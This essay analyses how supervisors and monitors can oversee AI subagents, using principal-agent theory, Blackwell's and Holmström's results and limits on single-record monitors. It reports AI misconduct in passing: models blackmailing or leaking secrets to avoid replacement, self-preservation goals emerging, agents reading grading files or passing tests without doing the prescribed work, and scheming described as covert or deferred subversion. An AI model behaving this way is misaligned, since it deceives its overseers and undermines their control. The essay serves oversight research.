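# Supervising delegated AI agents: does knowing the global plan improve oversight?

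## What does a supervisor of AI subagents see, and what is the global plan?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly picks an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result before picking the next. For a large task, one agent, the orchestrator, can divide the work, assign the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combine their results. A supervisor is whoever judges the subagents' work and can stop or correct it. The supervisor can be the orchestrator, a person or a separate AI system, and these do not all see the same things.

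A company might ask an orchestrator to move its customer database to a new system. The orchestrator creates one subagent to copy the records, one to check the copy against the original, one to adapt the company's application to the new system, and one to delete the old records. Deleting the old records is correct once the copy has been verified but disastrous before then, and the command may be identical in both cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), classes deleting a database as irreversible, along with executing a financial trade and sending an external email. It recommends stricter safeguards for these tasks than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

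### How orchestrators and subagents divide the work

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes one such arrangement. A lead agent analyses the user's question, works out a strategy and starts several subagents, which search for different aspects of the answer at the same time. The lead agent reads what they return and decides whether to start more.

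Developers split work among subagents partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Each subagent has its own context window, so it can read dozens of files and pass on a short summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using a subagent for any side task that would otherwise flood the main conversation with logs and search results. Independent subtasks can also run at the same time, so the whole job takes as long as the slowest subtask instead of the sum of them all. Subagents can also have specialised instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, gives the examples of a database-migration subagent with detailed knowledge of rollback strategies and data integrity checks, and a documentation reviewer that can read files but has no tool for changing them.

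In Anthropic's internal test, the 2025 research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic thought at the time that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents. The database migration has many such dependencies, yet the current toolkit offers subagents for this kind of work.

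Little information passes between the levels. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent normally starts with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file, a list of its tools and a prompt from the orchestrator. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the results of the orchestrator's earlier actions, so anything else it needs has to be in the prompt. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. Only the subagent's final message reaches the orchestrator, which may summarise it for the user.

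Much depends on how well the orchestrator writes its prompts. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of its lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the migration, the deletion subagent might receive only "delete the customer tables in the old database", and it could not tell from this whether the check had taken place.

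### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies to AI the vocabulary economists use to study what happens when one party does work for another. The principal is the person or system that delegates a task, such as the company that wants its database moved. The agent is the person or system to whom the principal delegates it, such as the orchestrator. One system can hold both roles. For example, the orchestrator is the company's agent and also the principal of the four subagents.

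Hidden action is what the agent does that the principal cannot observe. For example, an employee slacks off when nobody measures effort, or a checking subagent compares only a hundred rows and reports that the whole copy is sound. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. A used-car seller knows about defects that the buyer doesn't. Similarly, the copying subagent may have come across a batch of unreadable records and not mentioned them in its final message. As Rauba and colleagues point out, whatever stays in a subagent's context window is private information in this sense. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the result delegation produced. The company wanted 100,000 customer records in the new system and has 99,600, so the loss is 400 records.

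Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and the law has old rules about this. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the American legal definition of a subagent as someone an agent appoints to perform functions the agent has agreed to perform for the principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. Kolt leaves open whether an AI subagent should have to disclose what it knows only to the AI agent that appointed it, or also to the human at the top of the chain. The human may well know much less about the subagent than the orchestrator does.

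### The plan and the execution record

A supervisor of AI subagents can see either the global plan or the execution record without the other. The global plan sets out the overall goal, its division into subtasks, and the order and shared limits that the subtasks must follow. The execution record is a log of what an agent was told, wrote and did, and what its tools returned. People often use "context" or "visibility" for both without distinguishing them.

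A plan can be a few paragraphs of text. Anthropic's lead research agent wrote its plan to an external memory, because the system cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan might have gone with it. A plan can also be a formal object. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, built a system in which a module called the Supervisor turns the task into a directed graph without cycles. Each node of the graph is a subtask, and an arrow from A to B means that B needs the outcome of A. A subtask becomes ready once all the subtasks with arrows into it have finished. For the migration, the graph could have these arrows:

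- copy → check
- copy → adapt the application
- check → delete
- adapt the application → delete

Deletion has two arrows coming in, so it must wait for both the check and the application. A check that finds 400 missing records has finished, but its result should keep the deletion from starting. A usable plan therefore states which results allow the next subtask to start.

The shared limits apply to the subagents as a group. The migration might allow only one hour of downtime in total, or customer data might have to stay on the company's servers. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of such a limit, which OpenAI disclosed. Several agents building a spreadsheet together were told to use only local files. A technical fault prevented them from opening one another's saved files, and they ended up exchanging the spreadsheet through a file-hosting site on the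 open internet.

Plans also change during the work. In Li and colleagues' system, a revision step after each batch of finished subtasks rewrites the specifications of the unfinished ones. It also adds or removes nodes if the old graph no longer leads to the goal. A supervisor with an outdated copy of the plan could then object to correct work.

The execution record also has gaps. It usually consists of triples, each with a thought, an action and a result, and it doesn't break actions down any further. If the deletion subagent runs a script called "cleanup", the record contains that one command but not which files the script opened, which tables it emptied or which outside computers it contacted. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, which leaves the record without readable thoughts. Bühler and colleagues address part of this problem by running the agent in an isolated environment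 and logging network traffic and the requests that every program makes to the operating system. This gives a fuller account of what the agent did, but it doesn't include the plan.

### Four positions of a supervisor

How much a supervisor can tell about the deletion depends on the material it has. The four positions below are ordered from the least material to the most.

| Position | What the supervisor has | What it can tell about the deletion |
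|---|---|---|
| One action | A single command | The command removes customer records. Whether a copy exists is unknown. |
| Local view | One subagent's subtask and its whole execution record | The subagent had orders to delete these tables and did so. If the prompt claims that the copy is sound, the claim is visible but its basis is not. |
| Cross-agent view without the plan | The records of all four subagents | The check ended before or after the deletion began, and found so many errors. |
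| Cross-agent view with the plan | The same records, plus the goal, subtasks, order and shared limits | The deletion kept or broke the intended order, and every planned subtask did or did not take place. |

The step from the third row to the fourth is smaller than it may look, because the records include the orchestrator's prompts, and a careful reader can piece together much of the plan from them. Steps that were planned but never assigned are harder to recover. If the plan called for a backup before the deletion and the orchestrator never assigned it, there is no backup subagent's record to read, and the other records may show nothing wrong. How much the local view includes also depends on the orchestrator, which can copy the relevant part of the plan into a subagent's prompt. Anyone who reads that subagent's record then sees that part of the plan too.

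The orchestrator usually fits none of the four rows. It has the plan because it wrote it, but under an arrangement like Anthropic's it sees only the subagents' final messages, not their records. A final result can hide problems in how an agent worked. Bühler and colleagues ran AI agents on 77 tasks, three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests of the result, the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and had read the files used for grading in 7%. One agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. It named the right three and passed all nine tests, although none of the lookups its guidance prescribed had succeeded. An orchestrator that received only the answer would have had no reason to ask how the agent reached it.

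Other designs give the orchestrator more information. The Supervisor module of Li and colleagues has the whole graph and reads the outcome of every step, then marks the subtask as completed, failed or in need of more steps. The modules that do the work get only their own subtask, the results it depends on and their own history. This design comes close to the last row of the table.

A separate monitor, which examines agents' behaviour and raises alarms, more often has only a single action or the record of a single run. The rules in *AgentSpy* can raise an alert on one request to the operating system, such as an attempt to read a private key. AgentSight, an earlier system that Bühler and colleagues discuss, uses a second language model to judge from the record of one run whether something went wrong. Monitors are not technically limited to this. In Anthropic's toolkit, every message from inside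 a subagent identifies the call that started that subagent, so a program outside the agents could collect all the records and sort them by subagent, though someone would still need to supply the plan.

A human reviewer can often open every record of an agent's work but rarely has time to read much of it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how users who delegate long tasks go from making each decision to overseeing an agent that makes them, while the volume of activity outgrows what they can follow. The reviewer may work from the final result and a summary, and open a record only when something looks odd. People do, however, know what they wanted and never wrote down, which no log contains. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tidying up after a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep.

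A narrow view is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased analysis to ask for a subagent that has not seen the previous discussion.

### Finding a fault and correcting it

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. If 10 of 1,000 subtasks are bad, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 8 of the bad ones and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so most of its alarms are false.

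Published figures need care for the same reason. The general security rules of Bühler and colleagues detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The first figure counts categories, so it is not quite a detection rate for individual attacks. Zero false alarms in 50 runs might well occur even if the true rate were as high as about 5%.

Detecting a fault is also different from correcting it. According to Kolt, monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly notes that an AI critic in a research team may find a problem but have no authority to stop the work. Whether there is time to act depends partly on the type of rule. Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, which an agent breaks at a definite moment, from obligations, whose neglect is certain only when the run ends.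 "Never delete before a verified copy exists" is a prohibition, and "compare every record" is an obligation.

The arrangement of the agents matters too. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 system waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, so it could respond to a mistake only afterwards. That is usually good enough for a bad search result, because the lead agent can order another search. Recognising the premature deletion of the old customer records one minute later would raise a monitor's detection rate, but the company could get the data back only if somebody had made a backup.

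## When does more information help a principal, and does the theory fit AI subagents?

Showing a supervisor every subagent's record and the plan, as well as a single command, adds information without taking any away. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that extra information of this kind can't hurt someone who decides alone and can study all of it without spending time or effort. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when an extra piece of information is useful to a principal who pays an agent. It is disputed how much of the economics applies to AI subagents, which are unpaid.

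### Blackwell's result

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats a source of information as an experiment. The world is in one of several possible states, and the observer doesn't know which. For a supervisor, the states might be "this subagent is sound" and "this subagent is faulty". The state determines the probability of each experimental result. The observer sees one result, chooses an action and incurs a loss that depends on the action and the true state.

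An experiment α is more informative than an experiment β if, for any set of actions and losses, an observer with α can attain every expected loss that an observer with β can attain. This definition is demanding because it covers every possible decision problem. But if α meets it, an observer can choose α over β without knowing in advance which decisions will come up.

Blackwell also gives a way to recognise such a pair. α is "sufficient" for β if an observer who has seen only the result of α can use some random procedure to produce an imitation of β with the same probabilities as the real β in every state. Blackwell proves that α is then also more informative than β, since whoever has α can produce the imitation and do whatever the owner of β would have done. The 1951 paper proves the converse only for two states. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture from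 an online economics course, gives the general modern form, which says that one signal can be used to imitate another in this way exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker expects to do at least as well with the first signal as with the second. A Bayesian decision-maker is one who revises probabilities by the standard rule for taking account of evidence.

A supervisor who has the records and the plan can ignore the plan and act like one who has only the records. Teaching notes from Duke University (2025) make the same point about contracts, where an extra signal can't have negative value because the principal can ignore it. Likewise, a subagent's whole record is at least as informative as its final message because it includes that message.

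Many pairs of information sources have no ranking under Blackwell's theorem. For example, a supervisor with only the plan knows that the old customer data should be deleted last, while one with only the activity records knows when it was deleted. Neither can work out what the other knows, so which of them is better off depends on the decision they have to make. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a company should spend money on maintaining a good plan or on keeping fuller records.

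When there are only two states, information sources can be compared using two kinds of error, as Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. For a monitor, these are false alarms and missed faults. One source is more informative than another if it allows at least as high a detection rate at every false alarm rate.

### Holmström's informativeness principle

The extra information may not help at all, since "at least as high" includes equality. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asks when it makes a principal who writes a contract strictly better off.

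In his model the agent chooses an action *a*, usually how much effort to make, which the principal can't observe. The action and chance together produce an outcome *x*, such as the profit from a project. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, and has no reason to make an effort if the pay is fixed. Making pay depend on *x* provides a reason, but it also exposes the agent to bad luck, and the agent has to be compensated for that risk. The best contract is a compromise between incentive and risk.

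Suppose that both sides can also observe a second signal *y* before the agent gets paid. Holmström calls *y* valuable if some contract based on *x* and *y* makes both of them better off than the best contract based on *x* alone. He proves that *y* has no value exactly when the probabilities split in this way for every action:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The left side is the probability (or probability density, if the quantities are continuous) of seeing *x* and *y* together when the agent has chosen *a*. On the right, *g* does not depend on the action, and *h* does not depend on the new signal *y*. If we compare two actions by dividing one probability by the other, *g* cancels, and *y* disappears with it. In that case *x* is a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) with respect to *a*, meaning that *x* alone contains all the information the pair has about the action. If the probabilities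 do not split like this, *y* adds information and the principal can improve the contract, a result known as the informativeness principle.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, shows where the signal enters the contract. Let the agent choose between high effort, H, and low effort, L, and let the principal want H. The best pay s(x, y) satisfies

1/u′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ · [1 − f_L(x, y)/f_H(x, y)]

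u′ is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from one more unit of pay. It falls as pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. The constants λ and μ are positive. λ comes from the need to make the job worth accepting, and μ from the need to make high effort worthwhile. If a result is equally likely under both levels of effort, the bracket is zero and the agent gets a standard amount. If the result is more likely under low effort, the bracket is negative and the agent gets less. The signal *y* affects pay only through the ratio f_L/f_H, so a signal that doesn't change the ratio doesn't change pay.

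Holmström's example of a worthless signal comes from insurance. A householder can take precautions against a break-in, but once a burglar is inside, the size of the loss doesn't depend on those precautions. The amount stolen therefore adds nothing to what the break-in itself shows about the householder's care. The insurer should charge a fixed sum for any break-in and cover the rest. Similarly, if a subagent deleted every row in a table, the number of rows deleted could be worthless to its supervisor, because it depends only on how big the table was.

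In his example of a valuable signal, a repairman maintains a machine, and the principal sees how long it ran before it broke down. Some breakdowns start in a part the repairman can't control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault lay outside his control, because what the running time shows about his work depends on which part failed. The principal can also get a given amount of effort from him at lower cost.

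Any informative signal has some value, however noisy, if the principal can acquire it and use it in the contract at no cost. The principle doesn't establish how large that value is, and Holmström notes that it can be negligible. He also describes ways to reduce the cost of using a signal, such as acquiring it only after a bad outcome or only on randomly chosen occasions. For example, a supervisor could read the plan only after a destructive command and avoid most of the reading.

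The proof requires only that the agent not gain from a small change in effort, which is weaker than requiring that it prefer the chosen action to every alternative. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may fail where this shortcut is invalid. But the failures require an exact coincidence among the parameters, so they are not a great concern in practice. Otherwise, any signal that is informative in a suitably global sense has positive value.

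### How the plan changes what a deletion means

The plan for the database migration plays the same role as the report on which part of the machine failed. An example with invented figures shows how much difference it can make. Suppose each stage of a job has one subagent, which has a 2% chance of being faulty whatever the stage. Bulk deletion of records is due in 20% of stages. A faulty subagent bulk-deletes with probability 0.9, whether or not deletion is due. A sound one does so with probability 0.9 when deletion is due and 0.01 when it isn't, perhaps because it has misread its prompt. In 10,000 stages, the expected numbers are as follows.

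| | Deletion due | Deletion not due | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty subagents | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Deletions by faulty subagents | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Sound subagents | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Deletions by sound subagents | 1,764 | 78 | 1,842 |
| Faulty share of deletions | 2% | 65% | 9% |

A supervisor without the plan can use only the last column. A sound subagent deletes with an average probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, so by Bayes' rule

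P(faulty | deletion) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.188) ≈ 0.09

With the plan, the supervisor knows which of the other two columns applies. If deletion is not due,

P(faulty | deletion, not due) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

If the plan calls for deletion at that stage, sound and faulty subagents delete equally often, so the probability of a fault stays at 2%. A deletion command is therefore alarming only in stages where the plan doesn't call for it, and a supervisor without the plan has to use an average probability that is wrong in both cases.

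The plan by itself is not evidence about the subagent, because before any deletion the probability of a fault is 2% in every stage, whether or not a deletion is due. The lecture describes two ways a signal can be informative about an action. It can be direct evidence of what the agent did, as when somebody watches the agent work, or it can be evidence about the circumstances, which changes how the principal should read the outcome. The plan is the second kind. A deletion is 90 times as likely from a faulty subagent as from a sound one when it isn't due, and equally likely from both when it is. Since this ratio varies with the plan, the deletion alone is not a sufficient statistic under the condition above.

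On these figures, a monitor without the plan that flags every deletion catches 90% of faulty subagents and wrongly flags 18.8% of sound ones. A monitor with the plan that flags only deletions that aren't due catches 72% and wrongly flags 0.8%. To match that false alarm rate, the monitor without the plan would have to flag only about one deletion in 23, chosen at random, and would catch under 4% of faulty subagents. A monitor with the plan can still flag every deletion, so it is never worse off, as Blackwell's result requires.

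Whether the supervisor gains anything from knowing the plan depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake. Suppose it loses 1 by stopping a sound subagent and 5 by letting a faulty one continue after a deletion. It should then stop a subagent when the probability of a fault is above one in six. Without the plan, the probability of a fault after a deletion is only 9%, so the supervisor stops no subagents. Over the 10,000 stages it lets 180 faulty ones continue and loses 180 × 5 = 900. With the plan, it stops the subagents whose deletion was not due. It loses 78 by stopping sound subagents and 180 by missing 36 faulty ones, for a total of 258.

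Now suppose that the loss from a missed fault is 100. The supervisor should then stop a subagent whenever the probability of a fault is above about 1%, which means after every deletion, with or without the plan. The plan is as informative as before, but it no longer helps with this decision. With these figures, it helps only if the supervisor's threshold for acting is between 2% and 65%. Where a mistake would be catastrophic, a company may well want to require approval for every deletion, which it can do without knowing the schedule.

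The size of the gain also depends on the assumption that faulty subagents ignore the schedule. If a subagent deleted only when deletion was due but sent a copy of the customer data to an outsider, it would look the same as a sound one in this example, and the supervisor would need another kind of evidence.

The records of other subagents can partly substitute for the plan. Companies sometimes compare an employee's results with those of colleagues. This is useful, the lecture explains, because the colleagues' results are evidence about outside conditions that affected everyone. If all four subagents in the migration lost their connection at the same minute, the network probably caused the copying subagent's failure at that minute. A supervisor who saw only the copying subagent's records would be more likely to blame that subagent.

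### The argument for treating subagents as economic agents

So far a faulty subagent has been one that does the wrong thing, for whatever reason. Rauba and colleagues go further and claim that systems of AI agents should count as principal-agent problems in the full economic sense, with agents that have goals of their own and pursue them at the principal's expense. Their argument runs roughly like this:

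1. Each subagent acquires information that the principal does not automatically have when a decision falls due.
2. To be fully informed, the principal would have to get hold of every intermediate step of every subagent and process it all, which is costly.
3. Some information that bears on the task, about what the subagents knew and did, therefore stays unobserved at the time.
4. The subagents may have goals that conflict with the principal's.
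5. A subagent that has such a goal, has private information and is aware of the oversight can gain by withholding or distorting what it knows.

The second step of the argument differs for human and AI principals. A human gains little by delegating a task that takes longer to check than to do. People also can't rely on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. An AI principal can keep running, but its context window is limited. If each of four subagents fills a 200,000-token window and the orchestrator's window is the same size, the orchestrator can hold at most a quarter of their material at once.

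The fifth step is about what AI safety researchers call scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Rauba and colleagues hold that much of the vocabulary for scheming duplicates older terms from economics. "Covert subversion", in which a model works against its principal now and conceals it, is a case of hidden action. "Deferred subversion", in which a model behaves well to win trust and autonomy it can exploit later, is a case of hidden information about what type of agent it is.

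If the match is good, economists' remedies apply too. These belong to mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested people produce the result the designer wants. The designer can restrict which outcomes are possible and attach rewards or penalties to them. In the paper's example, the owner of a gold mine can't observe how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500, and the chance of a good find is two-thirds with hard work and one-third without. With a fixed wage of zero, the miner slacks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

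### Objections and replies

The miner works harder because he wants the $100, but Kolt doubts that AI agents have a comparable motive. Economists and lawyers design incentives that appeal to an agent's self-interest. AI agents arguably have none, in which case bonuses and shares in the profits would not motivate them. Developers might be able to build self-interest in, but this could backfire. An AI agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to manage.

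One reply is that principal-agent models use wages only for convenience. Anything the agent's behaviour is directed at obtaining could take their place, such as computing time or continued operation. Rauba and colleagues offer some evidence that AI models respond to such stakes, citing experiments in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed models in simulated situations where misconduct was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors. These results are reason enough to take conflicting goals seriously, but they don't show that a subagent told to copy a database has any stake in the result, or that a supervisor could steer it by offering computing time.

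Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that language models may not be rational maximisers, given that people aren't either. They answer that rationality is a deliberate simplification, and that it suits language models better than people because developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective. I find this unconvincing as it stands, because they write in their conclusion that training with custom reward signals has not prevented self-preservation goals from emerging. If so, the training objective is a poor guide to the goals a model ends up with. In Holmström's model, the principal knows the agent's preferences and can work out in advance how the agent will respond to any contract, but a principal who doesn't know a subagent's goals can't calculate the right bonus for it.

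Kolt also points out that the problem with AI agents is often competence, not motivation. A customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case is not pursuing a private interest, and no incentive would improve its answer. Similarly, a deletion subagent whose prompt never mentioned the check needs a better prompt.

Another objection is that the information gap could vanish when the agent is software. Anyone who controls the software can copy a subagent's entire record, which an employer can't do with an employee's memory, so a supervising AI could observe everything. Rauba and colleagues reply that models also store information in their internal computations, which nobody can yet read reliably. They add that there would be little reason to delegate at all if full observation required no resources.

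The first part of the reply is sound, but the information gap it leaves is much smaller than the one between an employer and an employee. The second part goes too far, because subagents would still save time and bring specialised tools even if reading every record were free. The principal also need not read the records itself, since a company could assign a separate monitor to each one. The more modest claim that *processing* all the records together is expensive still holds, and it is enough for the third step of the argument. But the information gap then depends on how much the principal can spend, whereas in Holmström's model the principal cannot see the action at all.

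The last objection Rauba and colleagues discuss is that nobody knows how to design mechanisms for AI agents that work as well as those for people. They answer that designers can restrict the possible outcomes or create incentives. Restricting outcomes is more secure because it works even on a subagent with no self-interest. For example, a company can withhold the permission to delete until the check has passed. An incentive scheme works only if the subagent responds to it, and they leave the design of such schemes to future research.

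### Instructions with gaps

It is also unclear what counts as the contract. Rauba and colleagues admit that the notion is ill-defined for AI agents (they cite a 2019 paper on incomplete contracting by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield) and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of contracting. For a subagent, the nearest equivalent is probably the orchestrator's prompt.

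A complete contract would specify what the agent should do in every situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that nobody can write one for an AI system because real situations are too varied to list and developers can't translate everything people value into a formula for reward. Contracts between people are also incomplete, but law and custom help fill the gaps. A contractor told to delete the old customer records would ask about the 400 that are missing from the copy, because anyone in that trade knows not to destroy the only copy of something. The prompt "delete the customer tables in the old database" doesn't include this rule, so whether the subagent follows it depends on its training.

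The plan can supply some of the missing terms. The deletion figures leave out this benefit because they assume that deletion is either due or not due, when someone has to decide which. If the plan allows deletion to start once the check has found no missing records, the supervisor can settle the case of the 400 records. If it specifies only that deletion follows the check, the supervisor can't tell whether this deletion is premature, even with the full plan. An incomplete plan is informative only about the situations its author foresaw. In other situations, the supervisor has to rely on what the principal would have wanted, which may not be written down anywhere.

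### What holds without incentives

Holmström points out an oddity in his model that helps to sort out which results apply to AI. The principal has designed the contract so that the agent will work hard, and she knows that he does, so a bad outcome must be bad luck. The best contract still lowers his pay when the outcome looks like the product of low effort, as if she were drawing conclusions from evidence, because otherwise he would have had no reason to work hard.

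A supervisor of AI subagents is in a different position because it doesn't know whether a subagent is faulty and uses the plan to find out. The mathematical condition is the same in both cases. With soundness in place of effort, the formula f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a) can be used to test whether the plan adds anything to the record, and the test involves only probabilities. Blackwell's result, the deletion calculation and the use of other subagents' records to tell a network failure from a bad subagent also involve only probabilities. These methods don't depend on whether the subagents want anything, so they apply equally to a scheming subagent, a confused one and a script with a bug, as long as the supervisor has reasonable estimates of how often each behaves in a given way.

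The claim that a valuable signal leads to a better *contract* does need an agent who responds to incentives, as do the claims that a bonus will bring out more effort and that a penalty will deter misconduct. Random inspection shows how much this matters. Holmström notes that if inspection reveals the action exactly and the penalty can be severe enough, even a tiny probability of inspection will make the agent behave. A company that inspected 1% of its employees' work under those conditions might see almost no cheating. If it inspected 1% of the work of subagents that are indifferent to penalties, it would find only about 1% of the faults.

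I therefore think the full principal-agent model is useful for generating hypotheses about AI subagents but poor for forecasting. Its statistical part is more reliable, and is enough to show that knowing the plan can help a supervisor a great deal.

### Assumptions that can fail

Blackwell's guarantee that more information never hurts relies on assumptions, even for a supervisor who only wants to draw correct conclusions. One is that the supervisor can ignore useless material without effort. A perfect reasoner can, but extra text takes people and language models time to process and may distract them from what matters. Another is that the agents do not react to being observed. The calculation treats the probability of an early deletion as fixed, but it could change once subagents can tell that someone is comparing their actions with the plan.

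The supervisor must also have an honest source, or at least know how often the source is dishonest. Suppose the orchestrator supplies the plan and marks deletion as due in every stage. A supervisor who knew this would ignore the mark and return to estimating a 9% probability of a fault for each deletion. A supervisor who trusted the mark would estimate 2% every time and do worse than without the plan.

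## When is a local view not enough?

In the deletion figures, a faulty subagent deleted records more often than a sound one, so a supervisor who saw only that subagent had some evidence of the fault. Other faults lie in how the work of several subagents fits together, and each subagent's record can look the same whether or not the fault is there. When that happens, a monitor that sees only one record, however good it is, can only guess whether there is a fault.

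### A limit on every test

A short calculation shows why. Let *v* be whatever the monitor sees, such as one subagent's execution record. In a good case the monitor sees *v* with probability g(v), and in a bad case with probability b(v). A test is a rule that raises an alarm on seeing *v* with probability t(v). This is 1 for records the rule always flags, 0 for records it never flags, and something in between if the rule involves a coin toss. Adding up over everything the monitor might see gives

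detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ t(v) · b(v) − Σ t(v) · g(v) = Σ t(v) · [b(v) − g(v)]

The sum is largest if the rule always flags the records that are more likely in bad cases and never flags the rest. No test can therefore do better than the total of the positive gaps between b and g. Statisticians call this total the total variation distance and usually write it as

½ Σ |b(v) − g(v)|

The sum is halved because b and g each add up to 1, so the positive and negative gaps have the same total, and the sum counts that total twice. The distance runs from 0, when good and bad cases look exactly alike, to 1, when they never look alike. If it is 0.3, a monitor that catches 90% of bad cases also flags at least 60% of good ones.

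The calculation does not depend on how the monitor reaches its verdict, so the same limit applies to a more capable model reading the same record or a person who studies it for a month. If the distance is zero, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, and an alarm does not change the probability of a fault.

When the distance is above zero, it is a less precise guide. In the deletion figures, it is 0.712 both with and without the plan, even though a supervisor who especially wants to avoid false alarms would much rather have the plan.

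By Blackwell's result, a wider view can increase the distance but never reduce it.

### Two subagents with a backup each

Suppose two subagents, A and B, each hold a backup of the customer data. The company wants to keep exactly one backup, because keeping two would breach its privacy rules. In a sound run, exactly one subagent deletes its backup, and it is equally likely to be A or B. In a faulty run, either both delete their backups or neither does, with equal probability. Nothing else in their records differs between sound and faulty runs.

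| What happens | Probability in a sound run | Probability in a faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| A deletes, B keeps | 1/2 | 0 |
| A keeps, B deletes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both delete | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both keep | 0 | 1/2 |

A's monitor sees a deletion in half of the sound runs and half of the faulty ones. The total variation distance for its view is zero, and the same is true of B's monitor. If either monitor flags every deletion, it catches 50% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 50% of sound ones, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

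Pooling the alarms carelessly can even make matters worse. If both monitors flag deletions and the company stops a run whenever either alarm goes off, it stops every sound run and only half of the faulty ones.

A supervisor can tell whether a run is sound from one bit per subagent, the yes-or-no answer to whether that subagent deleted its copy. The run is sound if exactly one answer is yes, and faulty otherwise. With both answers, the supervisor catches every faulty run and never raises a false alarm, so the distance for the pair is 1. The storage system's log would be a safer source for the answers than the subagents themselves, because a faulty subagent might be wrong about what it did.

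The information missing from a local view can therefore be very small. Here the supervisor needs only two bits from the two records, though the rest might run to hundreds of thousands of words. Either bit alone is useless. The supervisor also needs to know the plan's rule that exactly one copy should survive. A monitor that sees only A still has to guess, even if it knows that rule.

A more detailed plan would help. Suppose the orchestrator decides in advance that A will delete its copy and B will keep its copy, and tells both monitors. A's monitor can then flag a missing deletion, and B's monitor can flag any deletion. Every faulty run sets off exactly one alarm, and sound runs set off none. But the orchestrator has to choose early, perhaps before it is clear which copy is in better condition.

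This case is extreme because the chances are equal. If faulty runs destroyed both copies 80% of the time and neither copy 20% of the time, A would delete in 80% of faulty runs and 50% of sound ones, giving A's monitor a distance of 0.3. Real faults may well leave traces like this, but a monitor relying on such a weak trace would raise many false alarms.

### Faults that no single record shows

The order of subtasks can cause a fault of this type, as with a premature deletion in the database migration. The deletion subagent's monitor is missing only one fact, whether the check has passed, and that fact is in the checking subagent's record.

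Checking a shared budget requires a number from each subagent, not just a yes or no. Suppose the migration may cause one hour of downtime in total, and each of the four subagents takes the database offline for 20 minutes. Each is under the limit, but together they use 80 minutes. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) tested four tasks with a shared limit: dividing a budget, allocating staff, scheduling production and choosing a software team's work for the next few weeks. In one condition, each AI agent received only the description of its own subtask, and a program joined the results without review. None of the 120 runs in this condition, ten per task with each of three models, produced a valid result. Most of the failures disappeared when an orchestrator planned the assignments, passed results between the agents and resolved conflicts. Each agent's claim on the budget could look reasonable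 by itself, so checking the claims one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

The company could also divide the hour beforehand and allow each subagent 15 minutes. A local monitor can enforce that limit, but it would stop a subagent that needed 25 minutes even if the other three needed only 5 each, for a total of 40 minutes.

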